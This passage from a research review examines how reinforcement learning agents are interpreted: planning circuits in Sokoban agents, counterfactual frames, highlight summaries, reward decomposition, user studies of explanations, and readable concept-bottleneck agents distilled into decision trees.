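DRC agents can also give themselves extra time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes one that does this by pacing in circles at the start of some levels, and shows that training encourages the behavior.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on the map, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe's weights for an answer such as "left" form a list of 32 numbers, the same length as the activity at one square. Adding that list to the activity,

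$$g' = g + w_k$$

should make the network treat the square as if the answer were "left".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

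| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly worked much better than random ones, but random vectors still worked surprisingly often, some far better than others. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it, in which case part of the probe vectors' success has nothing to do with their meaning. The box edits in layer 3 are the best evidence that their meaning matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

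When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors and left out the "never" vectors, success fell a great deal for steering the agent's path but much less for steering the box's route. The direction vectors therefore do more to steer boxes than to steer the agent's walking.

Edits also improved the agent's play. In a new set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting first. Marking the entrance as a square the agent would later step onto, which a completed search should have found, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This is hard to explain as mere disturbance, since the agent still had to carry out a full solution afterwards.

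### Information the agent holds but may not use

The edits answer the objection that a probe may read information the agent doesn't use in its decisions. But probe accuracy is still not a good guide to where the network uses that information. In a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move, probes read the planned box pushes slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers hold the plan but only one changes it.

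*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a starker example, using an agent based on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. Probes could read information about the agent's situation from the network's activity. The researchers moved either the agent or its goal, then copied activity from the changed situation into the original one. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, while copying all the layers always did. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across the layers. A failed edit to one layer therefore doesn't show that the network ignores what a probe found there.

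Even a successful edit can be misleading, because it may give the network something that never occurs in play, as a blurred screen does. Bush and colleagues found that their edits succeeded less often when they made the added vectors too large. Resampling reduces this risk because it copies values from real situations, but the combination of old and new activity can still be unusual.

### The planning algorithm in the weights

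Finding the weights that build the map is a more demanding way to show that the agent uses it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this for another DRC agent, trained for 2 billion steps. This agent does receive a colour image, though one with only a single pixel for each square.

Researchers inspected all 96 channels in the agent's three layers and found that they could often read the plan without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They called 59 of the channels *path channels*. Some of these cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away, so the network can store two different pushes that the agent will make from the same square at different times.

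One test of the channel labels was to erase what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain why the path channels had the larger effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing channels with editing along a probe's vector, counting how often each made the agent take a chosen alternative action. For box movements, editing channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and editing along the probe's vector in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion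 is fair for the agent's movements but too strong for the boxes, where the probe did nearly as well.

#### How a route grows, stops and backs up

The *kernels*, or filter weights, that connect the path channels extend the plan one square at a time:

1. Near a box or a target, kernels that respond to the image start a short piece of route.
2. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. A backward kernel extends routes from the targets in the opposite direction. Other, weaker kernels make a route turn, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.
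3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the route and erase it, which gives another route a chance to grow.
4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one large level, this made the plan go through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They tested the fourth step by removing the connections between two directions, and both routes stayed active.

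This account also predicts that the agent should sometimes choose a longer route over a shorter one, because it takes whichever route connects first. The researchers planted two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one, which it would not have done if it always found the shortest route. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one.

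The account even helped the agent solve levels far larger than the 10 by 10 boards used in training. On big boards, the plan faded before the two ends of a route could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve one type of level on boards of up to 40 by 40 squares. Larger multipliers could leave it stuck on a wrong route.

### How far the claim reaches

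Together, these experiments are strong evidence that DRC agents plan in the sense Bush and colleagues defined. The kernels encode where a push will move a box, the negative values remove routes that can't work, and editing the routes changes what the agent does. But the agent doesn't simulate whole future positions one after another, as a chess program does, so it doesn't plan under a definition that requires this.

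An agent can contain a model of the game without using it to plan. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that agents which estimate the value of actions implicitly encode an accurate model of their environment if they are trained on a rich enough set of rewards. An outside observer can extract this model from the agent's value estimates, even if the agent never uses it to compare future actions. The theorem doesn't directly cover the Sokoban agents, because they were trained on only one reward function.

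Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They argue that the strength of a route works like an internal estimate of its value. This estimate ignores the route's length, unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes short routes anyway, because they connect sooner. Whether "mesa-optimizer" is the right term depends on whether competition between routes counts as pursuing a goal, but the experiment with the two planted routes shows that the estimate does differ from the reward.

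Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes its plan. But they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more agents trained with different seeds, so the main result doesn't depend on a single training run.

It is less clear how common such planning is in other agents. The DRC's grids match Sokoban's board square for square, which makes a map of pushes easy to store. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, where probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block. However, edits worked best in the first block, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. In chess, according to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Jenner and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero's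 network represents the best move several turns ahead, and that its choice of move depends on this representation in some positions.

AI systems have begun to repeat this kind of research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. The group had no internet access. On average, it recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings of the original study, which Chung had also worked on. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems that used some of the same models recovered far fewer findings. The group was better at finding information with probes than at using it to change the agent's behaviour, and it did not discover that the agent searches from both ends.

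## Explaining behaviour over time, and whether people can use the explanations

The routes that researchers found inside Sokoban agents cover dozens of moves, but many explanations of agents cover only a single move. Other methods try to convey more of an agent's strategy by showing people how a changed screen would change the action, which moments in a game mattered most, or what reward the agent expects and when. Researchers have tested several of these methods on people, with mixed results.

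### Why one action is often too little

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". The song may be a good choice each time, so explaining any single choice would miss the problem. Explaining the whole policy would be too broad, because the explanation would also cover everything the recommender does well. Of the papers in the three surveys that *BXRL* compares, 105 explain single actions and 192 explain whole policies, but only 11 explain sequences of actions within an episode.

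They propose defining a behaviour as a number that anyone can calculate from the policy. For a car that drives too close to the one in front, the number could be

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed collection of situations in which the car ahead is near. If the agent slows down with probability 0.9 in these situations, $m$ is 0.1, and if it does so with probability 0.2, $m$ is 0.8. Researchers can then look for the training data or inputs that raise or lower $m$.

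Somebody still has to choose the situations. If one agent overtakes when the next car is 20 metres ahead and another does so at 10 metres, a measure built from situations at 20 metres could miss the second agent's overtaking.

*BXRL* defines the problem but does not build a method to solve it, and its example agent receives a table of positions and speeds, not images. But the definition needs only the policy's outputs, so it should also work for pixel-based agents. In Pong, for example, $m$ could be the average probability of moving towards the height of the opponent's paddle on screens where the ball is at a different height.

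### Counterfactual frames

A counterfactual frame is a screen altered so that the agent would choose a different action. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill. If the agent would take a shorter route with a certain ghost removed, it was probably avoiding that ghost rather than failing to find the shorter route. Each frame concerns one decision, but several together may reveal a strategy.

The change should be as small as possible, but on raw pixels the smallest change that works is likely to be an adversarial perturbation, which people can't see. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore used networks that generate whole game screens. Their method has three main steps:

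1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Training pushes it to leave out anything that would reveal which action the agent prefers.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers say little about the action, the generator has to use the probabilities to draw whatever goes with it.
3. To make a counterfactual, the method searches for an internal state of the agent that is close to the original but favours the new action $a'$. It then gives the generator the action probabilities for that state, along with the original 16 numbers.

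The search minimises

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(z, a')\right)$$

Here $z_0$ is a compressed form of the agent's internal activity on the original screen, and $\pi(z,a')$ is the probability of the new action. The first term keeps the new state close to the old one, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely.

The search ensures that the internal state favours the new action, but nothing ensures that the agent would choose that action when shown the finished picture. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested such pictures on five agents, which chose the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time.

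#### Translating one action into another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues treated the problem like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They sorted game screens by the action the agent chose on each, then trained a generator $G$ to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The generator minimises

$$L_G = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}}, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

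$L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when a second network can tell the generated screen from a real one. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is high when a classifier, trained to predict the agent's action from a screen, doesn't predict the new action. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is high when translating the screen to the new action and back fails to restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

These frames produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent. That is a large improvement for games with five or six actions, but many frames are still mislabelled. One likely reason is that the generator learns to make frames that the classifier assigns to the intended action, and the classifier only approximates the agent.

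The test also has a weakness. The agents normally see four consecutive screens, but the method generates only one, so the researchers gave the agents four copies of it. Nothing then appears to move, which alone could change some of the agents' choices.

#### How a frame can mislead

One of the frames that Olson and colleagues generated for the submarine game Seaquest contained two submarines, although none of the generator's training frames did. They explain that its best prediction was to draw a submarine in both places. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent would react to a second submarine, when the frame only reflects the generator's uncertainty about where to place one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces another frame made by this method, in which the agent supposedly moves left but Ms. Pac-Man, the character it controls, is missing.

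These frames at least look wrong. It is harder to notice when a frame looks realistic but the agent wouldn't choose the stated action on it, and the only way to find out is to run the agent on that frame. Realism is also hard to judge by eye. When thirty people rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), Olson and colleagues' frames averaged 4.00 and actual game screens averaged only 4.97.

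#### Finding an agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual frames helped people find a flaw. They trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from view, until it scored about as well as a normal agent. After watching videos of both agents, 17 of 30 people correctly picked the flawed one. They then studied ten counterfactual frames for each agent, with the changes highlighted. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's frames. This time, 27 people picked the flawed agent. None had been able to name the hidden object at first, but 60% could after studying the frames.

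Another 30 people saw real screens instead. For each original screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one on which the agent had acted differently. The share of people who picked the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, which could be due to chance. The closest match often differed from the original in several ways at once.

The generated frames were useful even though most of them probably did not make the agent choose the intended action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues found that only 17% and 18% of such frames did so for these two agents. People could still find the flaw because they only had to notice which object never changed. Olson and colleagues had also adjusted their method to make the changes in the flawed agent's frames easier to see, so the two sets of frames may have differed for reasons other than the flaw.

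Huber, Demmler and colleagues tried a harder task, with three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. People saw five screens from each agent's games and had to choose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 with the screens alone, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' frames and 1.65 with the new ones. But neither kind of frame helped them choose the agent that would score more or survive longer. They were also no more satisfied with the frames than with the screens alone, and some complained about visual artefacts.

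#### Exact answers when the game is a list of variables

The generated frames are approximate because nobody can search all possible screens. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this problem in small games whose situations are short lists of variables, such as the positions of a taxi, its passenger and the destination. Starting from the current situation, its algorithm changes the variables one unit at a time and checks which action the policy takes. It finds both the smallest changes that alter the action and the connected set of situations in which the action stays the same.

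For a trained taxi agent about to pick up its passenger, this set contained just three situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. For a decision to drive south, the set contained 125 situations. A small set can therefore mean that an action is right only in special circumstances, rather than that the policy is fragile.

Elashkin and Grumberg note that the results may be hard to interpret if the variables are raw pixels. For a pixel-based agent, one could instead apply the method to the positions of objects in the console's memory and let the game draw each screen, though the number of combinations would grow quickly.

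### Summaries of important moments

Most of a recorded game is uneventful, so a person who watches only part of it may miss the moments that reveal what the agent can do. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips automatically. They measure the importance of a situation $s$ as the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action leads to about the same future reward, the agent's choice doesn't matter much. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the clips don't all show the same thing.

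The agents in this study chose actions using seven hand-made features. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) applied the method to agents that play from images, but the formula didn't work well. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which overlap, and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent has little experience of an action it rarely tries, so its estimate for that action can be arbitrarily low. They used the gap between the best and second-best values instead. The following made-up example compares the two formulas using four actions.

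| Situation | Values of left, right, up, down | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe junction | 50, 48, 47, 47 | 3 | 2 |
| Safe junction, but the agent has hardly ever tried "down" | 50, 48, 47, −20 | 70 | 2 |
| Ghost to the right | 50, 5, 49, 48 | 45 | 1 |
| Ghosts on every side but the left | 50, 5, 4, 3 | 47 | 45 |

The original formula ranks the second situation highest, although nothing is at stake there. The new formula corrects this, but it gives the third situation the lowest score, even though moving right would be a disaster. It selects moments when only one option is good and misses those when the agent has to avoid a single bad option.

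Both formulas rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that something is dangerous may give all its actions similar values when it meets the danger, and the summary may then leave out the moment just before the agent fails. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the situations that people would consider important. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a large gap doesn't always mark an interesting decision. In a small Pac-Man game, the largest gaps occurred when Pac-Man was right next to food, where hardly anyone would need guidance. Applying the formulas to PPO agents takes a further step, because their networks don't output action values.

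#### Do the clips help?

Amir and Amir showed people clips of two Pac-Man agents at a time and asked which one they would choose to play for them. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with the selected clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The early clips misled people because they showed the best agent taking risks, which people saw as a weakness. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied clips helped further in the hardest comparison.

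Huber, Weitz and colleagues found a similar benefit for image-based agents. They split 134 participants into four groups to compare selected and random clips, with and without saliency maps. People who saw selected clips without maps chose the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for random clips. They were also better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent.

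Adding saliency maps brought no significant improvement in either task. It may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words, but the evidence for this was weak. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought that an agent whose map lit up many areas was good because it considered more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned which information was important.

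These results also affect how to read tests of other explanations, because researchers who test saliency maps or counterfactual frames must choose which screens to show, and that choice can matter more than the explanation. To compare two agents, *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects moments where they disagree about what to do, so that the summary isn't filled with situations both would handle the same way.

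### What reward the agent expects, and when

A clip shows what the agent did but not what it expected to gain. In *reward decomposition*, researchers divide the reward into parts that people can name, and train the agent to estimate each part separately:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a Pac-Man agent estimates that going left is worth 12 points from dots and −9 from ghosts, while going right is worth 5 from dots and −1 from ghosts. The totals are 3 and 4, so it goes right. The separate estimates show that the agent is giving up dots to avoid ghosts, which we couldn't tell from the two similar totals. We can test this by removing the ghosts, in which case the agent should probably go left.

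The method requires a suitable reward and a specially designed agent, so researchers can't simply apply it to an agent that has already been trained. It is also of little use in a game like CoinRun, where the only reward is for the coin.

*Temporal reward decomposition* divides the estimate by time:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}] + \dots$$

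With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an estimate of 7.4 for total future reward could mean 7.4 points now or 10 points in 30 steps. Listing the expected reward at each step distinguishes these cases. Towers and colleagues tested a version that showed people a chart and a written description of the expected rewards for the next 40 steps. The forecast doesn't include what the agent will do to earn these rewards, and an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a certain half point or an even chance of one point.

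### Retrieving similar episodes from training

Towers and colleagues also tested the Dataset Similarity Explanation, which finds a similar screen from the agent's training and plays a video of what the agent did next. Every frame comes from the real game, so there are no missing characters or extra submarines. People also don't need to understand rewards or probabilities to follow the video.

The video is still only indirect evidence about the present decision. The policy changes during training, so an old clip may show something the finished agent would no longer do. Two screens that look alike can also differ in a detail that matters, such as which way a ghost is moving. Olson and colleagues had trouble finding close matches among 25 million frames, which suggests this could be a real problem, although they had the harder task of finding a similar screen with a different action.

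### Can people tell what the agent was trained to do?

Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation by asking people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man from images, each with a different reward:

- "Eat dots" gave 1 point for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" gave 1 point for each pill and each ghost eaten.
- "Survive" gave half a point for every step alive.
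- "Lose a life" took away half a point for every step alive, so the agent did best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, saw an explanation for each question and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it, each from 1 to 5.

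| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

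Only the videos helped people identify all four goals. Guessing would usually get between about 21% and 29% of 400 answers right, so the results for the next action and the saliency map are consistent with guessing. About 5 people in 100 would get at least three answers right by guessing, which is how many did with the saliency maps.

The results for expected rewards depend heavily on one goal. People recognised "lose a life" 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only goal with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. The average for the other three goals was about 30%.

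People who saw only the next action identified "survive" 46.5% of the time, but they chose it in 144 of their 400 answers, far more than its share, and did slightly worse than chance on the other goals. Their score on "survive" therefore doesn't show that the explanation worked for that goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred goals that make sense to a human player.

When people used the saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often chose "eat dots" for the agent trained to lose a life. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the network relied on the same objects they would consider important for a given goal.

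People's accuracy with the videos also depended on the goal. It was 69.3% for pills and ghosts but 40.5% for dots. People often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts, perhaps because both have to travel through the same maze.

#### Feeling sure without being right

People's confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy only with the videos, where they were right 31.2% of the time when unconfident and 60.3% of the time when very confident. With descriptions of the next action, 20.8% of the 48 very confident answers were right. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 23.9% of those 188 were right.

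The ratings of understanding were no better as a guide to accuracy. They correctly put the video first but were misleading about the other three methods. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, at 3.50 against 3.56, but were right about half as often with it as with the video. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these came second in accuracy.

Earlier studies found similar results. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose the better agent more often with selected clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Huber, Demmler and colleagues' counterfactual frames improved people's answers without making them more satisfied. A survey that Towers and colleagues cite found that only 16 of 74 papers on explaining agents included any user study, so most could not have measured whether their explanations helped people.

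### What the different tasks measure

Many earlier studies tested explanations by asking people to predict an agent's next action. But agents often have several equally good actions, so somebody who understands the strategy may still guess the wrong one. Huber, Weitz and colleagues report that two such studies, by Iyer and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, found no clear advantage for saliency maps. Olson and colleagues report that participants in the Anderson study sometimes did worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed in ways people find unintuitive.

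Choosing the better agent is a more practical task, but it also tests people's knowledge of the game. Huber, Demmler and colleagues point out that people often expect the Pac-Man agent that survives longest to score the most, although an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Somebody could therefore understand both strategies and still choose the wrong agent. They could also choose correctly after seeing one agent play badly, without knowing why it did.

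Identifying the goal depends less on single moves and on judging skill, but it favours explanations that show what happens next. A video of Ms. Pac-Man chasing blue ghosts nearly reveals the goal, while a saliency map is meant to show what affected one action. SARFA's poor result therefore suggests that people shouldn't try to infer an agent's goal from a single map. The maps may still be accurate, and they could help with other tasks, as they did for chess players solving puzzles.

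The study also had no group that watched ordinary clips of the finished agent, so we can't tell how much of the 53% came from finding a similar training episode and how much from just watching the agent play. Huber, Weitz and colleagues' results suggest that well-chosen clips can be useful without further explanation.

Another problem is that the study treats the reward used in training as the agent's goal. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, but the agent had learned to run to the end of the level. Under the study's scoring, a participant who worked this out from a video would be marked wrong. The problem is probably small for these four Ms. Pac-Man agents because they were tested in the game they had trained on, though Towers and colleagues note that the agents sometimes did poorly at their goals.

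#### One game and participants who weren't experts

Most of these studies used some version of Pac-Man. The game is convenient because people learn the rules quickly and an agent can have many different goals, but people also bring their own ideas about how to play. One of Amir and Amir's participants justified a choice by saying the agent "went the way I would have." In an unfamiliar task, such as controlling industrial equipment, people would have fewer expectations to mislead them but would also find it harder to make sense of a video. A developer looking for a fault also wouldn't have a list of four possible goals to choose from.

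It is unclear how much expertise would help. In Towers and colleagues' study, age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI or the game together explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. But few people in a general online sample are likely to have trained an agent, so this is weak evidence about specialists. In Huber, Weitz and colleagues' pilot studies, people familiar with reinforcement learning or deep learning found saliency maps easier to interpret. Expertise might help even more with the chart of expected rewards, since reading it requires some understanding of what a reward is.

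Better instructions might also raise the scores, since some of Towers and colleagues' participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The study did not check participants' attention after the opening questions. The ranking of the four methods could therefore change with other games or participants. The warning about confidence is better supported, because similar mismatches appeared in studies with different explanations and tasks.

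None of these Pac-Man studies asked people to predict what an agent would do after a change to the game. Researchers could show people an explanation, remove the ghosts or move the energy pills, and ask where the agent will go. They would then check the answers against what the agent does, not against the reward its designers chose.

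## Building policies that people can read

Researchers use saliency maps, probes and counterfactual frames to explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to build the agent so that it chooses its actions based on quantities people can name. A layer that forces this is called a *concept bottleneck*. If the layer outputs only the ball's distance and speed, the agent's action can't depend on anything else on the screen.

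### From objects to a rule

Delfosse and colleagues came across the Pong shortcut while studying agents of this kind, which they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Building one takes four steps:

1. An object extractor turns each screen into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's class, such as "ball", its current and previous position, its size, its colour and sometimes the direction it faces.
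2. Fixed functions calculate relations from the list, such as the horizontal or vertical distance between two objects, or an object's speed. People choose these functions, and training doesn't change them.
3. PPO trains a small network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from the relations and object properties.
4. An algorithm called VIPER copies the trained network into a decision tree, which then plays in its place.

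A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares one quantity with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which branch to follow, either to another test or to an action. In the game Skiing, for example, the player steers a skier downhill between pairs of flags. On one screen, the tree's output was "right" because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Presumably a positive distance means that the flag is to the skier's right, so the skier has to go right to pass between the flags. We can also predict how an intervention would affect the action. If somebody moved the flag so that the distance was only 10 pixels, the tree would take the other branch at that test, and we could follow it to the resulting action.

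The relations matter more to a tree than to a network. Suppose the right move in Pong is up when the ball is above the paddle and down when it is below. If the vertical distance between them is an input, a tree needs one test. If the tree receives only the two heights, it has to divide the paddle's range into bands and use a different threshold for the ball in each band. To be accurate to within 4 pixels over a range of 156 pixels, it would need 20 bands and 39 tests. A network can subtract one height from the other. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse in only one.

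### Copying a network into a tree

Training a simpler model to copy a network is called *distillation*. The obvious way is to record the network playing and fit a decision tree to its choices. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead it into situations the network never got into, where the tree has no examples to follow.

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree play during training. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe its core procedure:

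1. The network plays, and the algorithm records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. The algorithm fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays. For each situation it reaches, the algorithm records what the network would have done there.
4. The algorithm adds the new examples to the old ones, fits another tree to all of them, and repeats the last two steps.

A small tree can't copy everything, so the algorithm also gives each situation a weight:

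$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the return from following its own policy, and the second term is its estimate of the return after the worst available action. Suppose that when the ball is far away, these estimates are 0.80 and 0.79. The weight is then 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the estimates are 0.80 and −0.60, the weight is 1.40, so a copying error there counts 140 times as much.

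This is nearly the same gap between action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select video clips, so it probably has the same weakness with actions the network has rarely tried. PPO doesn't estimate action values, so researchers who distill a PPO network, as in a SCoBot, have to get the weights from somewhere else or weight all situations equally.

Kohler and colleagues found that letting the student play worked better than simple copying on standard control tasks and simulated robots. On Atari games, the weighted version worked best.

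### Results on nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary pixel-based PPO agents after 20 million frames of training. They also tested "guided" SCoBots, for which people removed inputs that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. The table shows human-normalised scores calculated from the published averages.

| Game | Pixel-based PPO | SCoBot without guidance | Guided SCoBot |
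|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| Bowling | 57% | 61% | 83% |
| Boxing | 2,148% | 2,310% | 1,640% |
| Freeway | 114% | 111% | 111% |
| Kangaroo | 25% | 91% | 134% |
| Pong | 105% | 107% | 108% |
| Seaquest | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Skiing | −46% | −46% | 83% |
| Tennis | 148% | 169% | 154% |

Delfosse and colleagues are roughly right that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel-based agents on every game, but the guided agent did clearly worse in Boxing. One possible reason is that the guidance removed the boxers' previous positions, which may look unimportant to a person but which the agent needed to tell how the boxers were moving.

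The pixel-based agents were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn to find the objects, which takes time, and 20 million frames is a short training run for Atari. Delfosse and colleagues' own pixel-based agents averaged 13,297 points in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games, with rewards clipped during training. The best SCoBot averages on the newer version were 4,050 and 5,080. The newer version is harder because it sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so these scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that pixel-based agents can play these two games much better than the table implies.

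### Repairing an agent by editing its inputs

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the Pong agent by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unguided SCoBot, so the repair did not lower the score.

This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a player could legitimately use the opponent's position to decide where to aim. The agent managed without it by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. It could also play against the invisible opponent, which was certain in advance because hiding the opponent doesn't change the agent's input.

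The same repair would be much harder with a pixel-based agent, because researchers would have to erase the opponent from every screen or vary its behaviour during training. But even with a SCoBot, somebody has to read the tree, notice the strange rule and know enough about the game to see why it is a problem.

Named quantities also make it easier to write new rewards. In Kangaroo, where agents had punched monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving along each floor towards the joey and for climbing. Agents trained with this reward completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed. So even when people can read every term in a reward, they may not foresee what it will encourage.

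### Where the object positions came from

The main caveat is that Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots the objects' positions instead of having them find the objects in the image. The positions came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the console's memory with almost no mistakes. The experiments therefore show what an agent can do when it is given accurate positions, but not that a readable agent can match a pixel-based one when both have only the screen.

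To find out how much this matters, they simulated a detector that missed each object 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with these errors learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

This is encouraging, but the test used the network version of the agent, not the tree. Trees may be more sensitive, because a tiny error can push a quantity across a threshold. For example, if the left flag in Skiing is really 17 pixels to the skier's right, and both positions have errors of the simulated size, the measured distance will fall below the 15-pixel threshold about 32% of the time. A wrong move this close to the threshold might do little harm, but a tree contains many thresholds where such errors can occur.

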